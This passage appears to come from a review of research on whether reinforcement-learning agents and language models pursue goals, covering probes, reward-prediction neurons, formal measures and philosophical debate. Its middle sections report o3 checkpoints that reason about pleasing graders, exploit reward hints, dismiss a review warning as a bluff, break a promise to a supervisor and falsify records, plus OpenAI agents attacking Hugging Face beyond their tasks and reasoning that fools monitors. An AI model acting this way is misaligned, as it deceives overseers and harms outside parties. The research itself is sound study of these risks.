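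The transferred weights don't show where the original agent kept a goal, because they came from training on the new reward. They may only have strengthened reactions the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow. The researcher thinks the agent has reflexes tied to specific goals, which further training can strengthen separately, but lacks a common set of weights that could direct it to any given goal. The evidence for this is limited because the probes could detect only simple patterns and might have missed a goal represented in another form. But the interpretation fits how Craftax works, since an agent that collects wood near trees and fights when a zombie approaches can earn many of the game's rewards without representing any of them as a goal.

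## Do language-model agents represent the objectives they pursue?

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in a very large body of writing. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and an automated scorer, called a grader, rewards the attempts that pass. An agent built on such a model acts by writing text, such as a command that a computer then runs.

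A language-model agent starts its trial and error with knowledge learned from text, whereas the corridor agent starts with none. It can head for the exit of an unfamiliar maze on its first attempt because it has already learned what mazes and exits are. Users state the task in words, which makes the model a goal-conditioned policy with a very wide range of possible goals. Many models also write out reasoning before they act. Each token they write becomes input for the next, so a written plan can guide the action that follows it.

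### The goal in the prompt and goals from training

When a prompt includes an instruction to reach the square marked G, the goal is part of the model's input, as the numeral 5 was for the goal-conditioned corridor agent. Finding information about G inside the model may therefore show only that the model encodes the prompt. Training may also have instilled a goal that isn't in the prompt. Changing the prompt should change a goal that comes from it, but a goal from training should persist across prompts and become apparent when the two goals conflict.

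Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program, and the agent's training rewarded code that passed a grader's tests. A good fix normally passes the tests too, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it is pursuing a good fix or the grader's approval. If one test contains a mistake, the agent has to choose between them. Code that passes the faulty test suggests that the agent is pursuing the grader's approval, although the agent could also have taken the test as evidence of what the user wanted.

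### Finding the way through a text grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a goal given in a prompt. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave the model a grid of symbols, told it that A was the agent, G the goal and # a wall, and asked it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes.

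The agent chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only 66.6 per cent of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Reflecting the grids, rotating them, transposing them or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. This counts against a fixed tendency like the CoinRun agent's, since an agent that always ran right would fail in a reflected grid. But these changes wouldn't affect an agent that simply tracked the letter G either.

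In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time, which an agent that only approached G could not have done. But the agent had been told in its prompt that keys open doors and that it should fetch the key if a door blocked its path, so it didn't have to work this out for itself.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, and in 75.5 per cent of runs in identical grids without the key.

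The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. However, the prompt for these grids still contained the rules about keys and doors, including a prominent reminder to pick up the key before trying to open a door, so the attraction to keys could have come from the prompt. Removing those rules, or replacing the key with a meaningless symbol, would help separate the two explanations.

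### A map and a plan inside the model

To find out what the agent represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. Each probe used these activations and the coordinates of one square to predict what was there. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on 11 × 11 grids. It identified the goal and the agent more reliably than the walls, but tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent too. The positions it rated most likely for the goal and the agent were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones, even on the largest grids.

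This probe had about 3 million weights, compared with 160 for the simplest Sokoban probe, so it could do much more calculation of its own. A linear probe scored only 39.1 per cent, and the researchers infer from this that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. That inference is weak because a linear probe adds one contribution from the activations to another from the coordinates, so the activations cannot change which coordinates it identifies as the goal. It would do badly even if the model stored the goal's position in a simple way.

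A move that is wrong on the true grid might be right on the grid as the agent represents it. To check this, the researchers worked out the best options for each move on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

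A wrong move can also look right on a decoded map by chance. In open areas, up to two of the four possible moves are best, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many mistakes look right. In the densest mazes, where only one move is ever best, 37.4 per cent of wrong moves looked right on the decoded map. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the true grid better, with an average of 86.9 per cent of moves being best on the true grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. The decoded maps matched more moves when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but extra positions also make it easier for any move to count as right.

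Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. From activations recorded before the agent reasoned, their best decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1 per cent of the time, but routes have regularities that a decoder could exploit. If, say, 60 per cent of moves repeated the one before, guessing a direction and predicting a straight line would get all five right 0.25 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 3.2 per cent of the time. Some of the decoder's success could come from such regularities, and the rest from a plan or from information about the grid that will lead the agent to similar choices later.

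After the agent had reasoned, the decoder predicted the first move much better, with 66.5 per cent accuracy, but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell, from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards. The researchers interpret these results as a sign that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the layout of the grid towards representing its next action.

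To test whether the agent uses any of this information, the researchers took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the agent's choice in 456 attempts. Copying those of all the layers together always did, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer.

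The experiments on GPT-OSS-20B don't prove that the decoded map or plan guides the model's choice. Changing every layer at the grid's tokens is much like giving the model a different grid, and changing every layer just before the answer is much like copying the answer, so neither test shows that the model uses the map or plan. The changes that failed don't rule this out, because the model can get the goal's position again from the prompt while it reasons, or from layers the researchers didn't change. In the cheese-maze network, by contrast, changing one activation often redirected the agent.

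### Estimates of reward

A language model can also learn by trial and error while its weights stay fixed, because its earlier attempts and their rewards remain in the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 70B a simplified two-step task. The model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then left or right again for a reward. After seven rounds of random choices and 23 of its own, it had often learned the best policy. Q-learning described its choices better than a rule that counted only immediate rewards, and far better than a rule that repeated earlier choices.

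The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error of a Q-learner fitted to Llama's choices, so the two shared about a third of their variation. When the researchers set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less reward and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature least related to prediction error did not make Llama behave less like a Q-learner.

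This is causal evidence of something like reward prediction. It doesn't show that Llama had reward as a goal of its own, because the prompt told it to maximise reward. We also can't tell from a prediction error which result the model is seeking. Demircan and colleagues found similar signals when Llama predicted a random walk between named points with no rewards, so Llama may use the same kind of calculation for prediction more generally.

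Models may also estimate their own chances of success. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a problem correctly. The predictions were moderately accurate before the model had written anything, and remained so when the probe used fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer, which the researchers call "value neurons".

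They also looked for prediction errors within an answer. They had the model finish the answer many times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it succeeded. If 4 in 10 attempts succeed when they start before a paragraph and 9 in 10 succeed when they start after it, the prediction error for that paragraph is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, ignoring discounting. A small set of neurons tracked these changes. In the examples they show, the neurons' activity peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a logical mistake.

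A version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning solved 75.2 per cent of a set of maths problems. Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer to zero reduced this to between 1.2 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer, whereas zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Factual recall was tested for only one layer, and scores changed by less than 4 percentage points.

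Xu and colleagues describe these interventions as preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones whose activations are unusually large. The neurons may also have another function that the model needs for mathematics. Removing an estimate of success should make a model worse at judging its chances, but it should ruin the model's mathematics only if the model relies on the estimate to reason. Even an accurate value estimate can have no influence on the policy, as with CoinRun's critic.

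### Reasoning about the grader

Some models write about reward in plain words. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints (saved copies) of the company's o3 model from reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. In one example, the model was deciding how to answer a safety board and wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

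Reasoning about graders became more common as training went on, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model would misbehave. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify records, it mentioned graders more often even though its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

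*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test in which a hint about what would earn reward conflicted with a direct instruction. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3. It also deciphered hints written in a deliberately obscure programming language. It still sometimes exploited the hint when told that humans would review its reasoning if it did, and it sometimes reasoned that this warning was a bluff. The hint was in the prompt, but the growing preference for it over the instruction must have come from training.

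A much larger case comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how about 700 OpenAI agents came to attack an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

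The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, the scorer had no such check. The agents' response to a check that wasn't there is good evidence that they represented the scorer and what it would accept. They also recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks, so the prompt alone doesn't explain it. METR's evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' messages and written reasoning, and there was so much text that METR had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to analyse it.

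### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's reasoning shows that it thinks about the grader, but not how much those thoughts affect what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents about a world where the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task.

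The method resembles outcome devaluation because the researchers change, outside the task, what the model believes an action will earn. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership prefer but never how a model responds, so the model can't copy a behaviour from them. The two preferences also need to conflict. If the documents described only a grader's preference for double quotation marks in code, a model trying to please its developers might infer that they share it.

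In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted it to finish the task. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave similar results.

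Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear in some tests and mixed in others. Preferences between the other parties changed much less. The method also gave sensible results for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

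These results satisfy much of Dickinson's criterion for goal-directed action, since the late checkpoint's choice changed appropriately when its belief about what the grader would reward changed. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not explain the drop to 9 per cent. But the o3 results come from one training run, before safety training, so they don't describe the released model. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

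### How far to trust written reasoning

Written reasoning is the only evidence discussed so far in which a goal can appear explicitly. It can also affect what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's written remarks that a situation looked like a test influenced how often it misbehaved. But a stated goal is still an output of the network, which may have reached its decision in another way.

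A model's written reasoning can omit things that influence its actions. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled runs, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. This suggests that an unstated representation was helping to select actions, although the intervention could also have lowered the reward by disrupting the model in other ways.

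Further training can make written reasoning harder to interpret. In the scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about graders fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had learned not to write about the grader.

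A model may also write reasons that justify its answer but did not lead to it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) tested models that reason before answering and reports that reinforcement learning can induce motivated reasoning that fools monitors. In most of its tasks, separate training runs rewarded opposite tendencies in the answers. If a model argues for whichever tendency was rewarded, the reward explains its answer better than its stated reasons do.

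Even accurate reasoning about reward may not reveal why a model pursues it. A model could pursue a high score as an end in itself or to keep its developers from modifying it. Either motive would lead it to reason about the grader, and *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that asking the model doesn't settle which one it has. When asked about reward, the late checkpoint reasoned at length about what the questioner wanted to hear, in ways that would support almost any interpretation.

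## How should a machine's goal-directedness be measured and described?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in crediting a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He distinguished the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, from the intentional stance, in which we assume that it will act rationally on certain beliefs and desires. For example, an onlooker who has never seen the trained corridor agent's table can still predict its steps by assuming that it wants to reach cell 5 and knows the way. On Dennett's view, that success justifies crediting the agent with this goal and knowledge, whatever the table contains.

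The intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss Dennett's example of a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description ("start heating when it is too cold") is about as simple as the intentional one ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The stance is much more useful for AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching through moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The stance can therefore work very well for a system that only reacts.

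### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer compares two explanations of a system's actions. A "device" reacts to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule, with occasional exceptions. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If the observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

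P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [ P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device) ]

In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. It favoured "agent" even more strongly when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever produce such a path. The calculation classified both running in circles and following the walls as device behaviour, although an onlooker might have said the wall-follower wanted to avoid walls.

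This comparison is inconclusive for the corridor agent. Suppose the observer considers two explanations, an agent whose goal is cell 5 and a device that always steps right. Right is the best step towards cell 5 from every cell, so both explanations make the same predictions, and the probability of each stays at one half however long the observer watches. Extending the corridor to nine cells and starting the system in cell 7 would help, because the agent should then go left and the device right. But the Q-learner would do neither reliably, because its Q-values for cell 7 would still be zero.

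### Goal-directedness in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between two labels with a continuous score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions if we assume it is pursuing a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

The supposition has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. For every level of average utility that is attainable, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that attains it. Such a policy builds in no assumption about the system beyond how well it does. The score comes from whichever of these model policies best predicts the real one:

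MEG = max over m of E [ Σ ( log₂ m(action | situation) − log₂ (1 / number of actions) ) ]

Here m is a model policy, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows its real policy. Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits.

For a single choice between two actions, suppose the system takes the better one with probability p. The model policy that predicts it best also takes the better action with probability p, so the formula becomes

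MEG = p × log₂(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / 0.5)

A system that always takes the better action scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. One that takes it 70 per cent of the time scores 0.7 × 0.485 − 0.3 × 0.737 = 0.12 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A system that takes the better action only 30 per cent of the time also scores 0.12, because consistently avoiding an outcome is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistently seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a system could be given a negative score instead.

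Scores add up over a series of decisions. If the corridor agent has only four steps to get from cell 1 to cell 5, it must step right every time, so the trained Q-learner scores 4 bits. A planner that works out the route afresh at each step also goes right four times and gets the same score. The formula uses the probabilities of the actions and the way the environment responds, so how the system arrives at those probabilities doesn't affect the score. The network that copies the Q-learner's policy would also score 4 bits, although it has no goal on Butlin's account.

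The score also depends on how hard the task is. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a windy cliff-top grid in which the rewarded region covered between one and four squares. The score measured against the true reward was 37.8 for one square, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. Larger regions are easier to reach by luck, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is goal-directed. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so their goal looked narrower than the one the reward defined.

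An analyst must also choose which outcomes the utility function may refer to. If it can refer to the policy's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. But if the analyst leaves out the outcome a system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

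The measure also covers only situations in which the analyst has run the policy. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" would have the same score.

### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper argues against judging a system only by what it does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything designed for the purpose, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

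One of their examples is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It slides the way it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the ice changed so that the mouse slid the way it chose with probability only 0.25, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that learned of the change and began choosing left would be an agent under this definition.

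The experimenter has to alter the ice for many rounds so that the mouse has a chance to learn of the change. Further changes can distinguish ends from means. If the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, and it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify a system's decisions and goals, though the proof assumes that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can make every change required.

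To apply the definition to the corridor agent, suppose someone swaps the effects of "left" and "right" after its values have converged. If learning is still on, the agent first bumps into the wall in cell 1. Each failure multiplies the value of "right" there by 0.95, taking it from 0.729 to 0.693, 0.658 and then 0.625. The value of "left" is 0.656, so after three failures the agent tries "left" and begins to relearn its route. If learning is off, it keeps choosing "right" and stays in cell 1, apart from any random steps.

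The learner therefore counts as an agent, but the frozen table does not. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning in general and make a similar argument about thermostats. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

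Some frozen policies, however, can adapt. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network changed its choices in response to recent rewards while its weights stayed fixed. A planner that records where its actions lead can also adapt, and a language-model agent may do so as soon as its prompt explains the change. The definition may therefore apply to the learner, the policy or both, depending on whether the policy can use new information about its situation after training. The way a policy adapts can also reveal the causal structure it is responding to, as a simulated doctor's treatments did in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024).

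*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition under the name "functional agency". The name fits because meeting the definition requires no particular internal state. The learning Q-table, for example, meets it without containing anything that stands for cell 5.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition gives a yes-or-no answer and depends on how the analyst draws the causal model. The analyst has to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". In an example from MacDermott and colleagues that has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice but lacks those labels, the procedure no longer finds an agent. They also admit that Kenton and colleagues' approach handles new conditions better than their own measure, which they suggest running in deliberately changed environments. For CoinRun, that would mean moving the coin.

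### Correcting for ability

A system can do badly because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights just as accurately while building.

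The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose, to invent an example, that a model measures accurately enough to build towers of 16.8 cm but builds towers of 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, or 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and could reach only 16.2 cm scores 1 for the same towers.

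Everitt and colleagues tested the goal-directedness of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In some tasks, a model had to split blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the test program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, especially those that required gathering information, where they often took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on others, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little.

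These models are now old, and the study excluded models that reason at length before acting because those models often made up the environment's responses. The method will stay useful longer than the scores, but it assumes that a task is no harder than its parts. A model might measure well and stack well but be unable to keep track of both, and the formula would then count a missing ability as a failure to try. Everitt and colleagues report that the shortfall differs from the general decline in performance as a model's input gets longer, which rules out one version of this explanation.

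Their score also requires the experimenter to supply the goal, so a model that builds tall towers to get a grader's approval can score as highly as one whose goal is the tall towers themselves.

### Whether there is a fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model researchers have chosen for it, not a property of the system itself.

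Their best argument is that any candidate goal can always be divided into more specific ones. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now or be content to claim it for later. An experimenter can offer it a different cheese or a delay, but these tests distinguish only some of the possibilities. Similarly, the corridor agent's goal could equally well be described as reaching cell 5, the last cell or the place where the run ends.

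Analysts have to choose a description, but that doesn't make their results arbitrary. Two analysts who agree on the outcomes, environments and policy will calculate the same score. An experiment can also decide between particular descriptions, as moving the coin did between "get the coin" and "reach the end". It is a fact that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, even if no experiment could identify a single complete description of what it was pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is therefore a good reason to report which alternatives an experiment ruled out, but a weaker reason to think there was no goal to find.

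They also consider a mouse in a grid without cheese. Nothing it does can affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero for that goal on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, whether it is searching hard or wandering about. As with the cat at the empty mousehole, the measure misses this difference. To detect it, an analyst would have to look at what the mouse does when cheese might be present, or at its brain activity.

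Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal states, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and then nothing inside it would distinguish cheese from other yellow things.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines a policy as goal-directed if it is more likely to arise by optimising a randomly chosen reward than by picking a policy at random. Xu and Rivera train classifiers to tell the difference. To extend the idea to language models, they trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B to reproduce solutions to maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on only one random token per solution. A classifier that read the copies'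 activations could tell the two kinds apart, even on copies trained with a second set of problems. This is evidence of how a model was trained, but nobody has shown that models trained with less frequent feedback are more goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution about reading goals from raw weights, but most of the internal evidence about planning comes from activations, and researchers checked it with interventions. Separately trained networks can also share a mechanism, as Taufeeque and colleagues found in Sokoban, though this isn't guaranteed.

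Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead studying how systems behave in realistic simulations with several agents, without assuming that each system has a goal inside it. Such simulations would usefully show, for example, how persistently a system pursues an outcome when other agents get in its way. But because they test only behaviour, they could not distinguish a planner from a lookup table that copies its behaviour in every simulated situation.

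### Intent without a plan

Ashton and Franklin (2022) raise a different challenge in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. They argue that a model-free agent can intend an outcome even though it doesn't plan or predict what its actions will do. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking.

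People do many things intentionally without deliberating first, and Ashton and Franklin see no reason to require deliberation of machines. The law doesn't always require it of people either. Someone who kills without calm reflection after being provoked may bear less blame, but isn't cleared altogether. There is also a practical reason to look for intent in machines. Offences such as fraud depend on intent, so if model-free agents could never intend anything, such laws would not cover what they do.

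Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal scholar Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent's reward function could stand in for the wanting. Its training could stand in for the belief and for acting on it, since training made the action more likely because the action led to X. They concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. Duff also offers a test of failure, which says that people intend a result if they would consider their action a failure without it. For an agent with a value function, Ashton and Franklin suggest testing for something like disappointment.

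The corridor agent passes that test only in a limited sense. If it enters cell 5 and gets no reward, its prediction error is 0 − 1 = −1. But the error would be the same wherever the designer had put the reward, so the test identifies the agent's aim as reward rather than reaching cell 5. Once learning is turned off, the agent no longer calculates prediction errors.

The comparison between Q-learners and human habits is also imperfect. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action can be intentional if the person consciously formed a relevant intention earlier. A driver who brakes without thinking once decided to learn to drive safely, but in the Q-learner's case only the designer made such a decision.

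They conclude that model-free agents may count as intentional only in conjunction with the environment that trained them. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues conclude about the learner, and on that reading the disagreement with those who require planning is smaller than it looks. A court could reasonably ask what a trading program's training rewarded and which harmful steps were necessary to earn that reward. The answer would not show that the program foresaw the harm or would stop if told about it.

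### The case for internal evidence

Other researchers want evidence from inside the system because good behaviour can have more than one explanation. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals may still appear helpful, because being helpful serves those goals. Success at a task is weaker evidence of what a system is pursuing when the system is more capable. A high score on any of the behavioural measures would not be enough to establish the system's goals.

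Internal evidence can't replace behavioural evidence, because researchers still have to see how behaviour changes when they alter an internal state. MacDermott and colleagues suggested combining the two by letting their utility functions refer to a network's internal activations as well as to outcomes in the world. They had not yet tried this, and they thought methods for reading networks were still too immature to replace behavioural measures.

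### What each description predicts

Much of the dispute is about which words to use. Four common descriptions of an agent imply different predictions about what it will do when something changes. In the table, X is an outcome such as reaching the cheese, and the agent is not learning unless stated otherwise.

| Description | The reward moves away from X | X moves to a new place | A better way to reach X appears |
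|---|---|---|---|
| "Was trained towards X" | No change, but if learning is on, a gradual shift to whatever now earns reward | No firm prediction, since the agent may follow something that went with X | No firm prediction, but if learning is on, the agent may find it by trial and error |
| "Behaves as if it wants X" | Keeps pursuing X | Follows X, provided that earlier tests included similar moves | Uses it, provided that earlier tests included new ways of reaching X |
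| "Represents X" as a goal | Keeps pursuing X | Follows X if it can detect the new place | Uses it only if it can connect it with X |
| "Plans for X" | Keeps pursuing X | Works out a new route once it knows the new place | Uses it at the first opportunity, if it knows where it leads and considers it |

If X is reward itself, the first column changes, because an agent that plans for reward should go to the new place as soon as it learns that the reward has moved.

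The first description concerns the agent's training history, and it is true of the CoinRun agent in every level because the designers rewarded it only for coins. The second is true only in levels where the coin is at the end. Someone who had watched a thousand training levels and reported that the agent wanted coins would have summarised those levels accurately but been wrong about a level with the coin somewhere else.

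The door from cell 1 to cell 4 shows how the second description differs from the fourth. The Q-learner behaves as if it wants to reach cell 5, but only a planner would use the door as soon as it learned where the door led.

Unlike the second description, "represents X" implies that changing the internal state should redirect the agent while the world stays the same. The maze network passed a version of this test when researchers moved its internal mark for the cheese, but that result doesn't show that the network plans to reach the cheese.

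Even the description "plans for X" needs qualifying. Someone who knew only that the Sokoban network planned would have expected it to take any shortcut that opened up, but it sometimes kept to its old route. A more useful description would add that the network may stop looking for a better path once it has a complete one.
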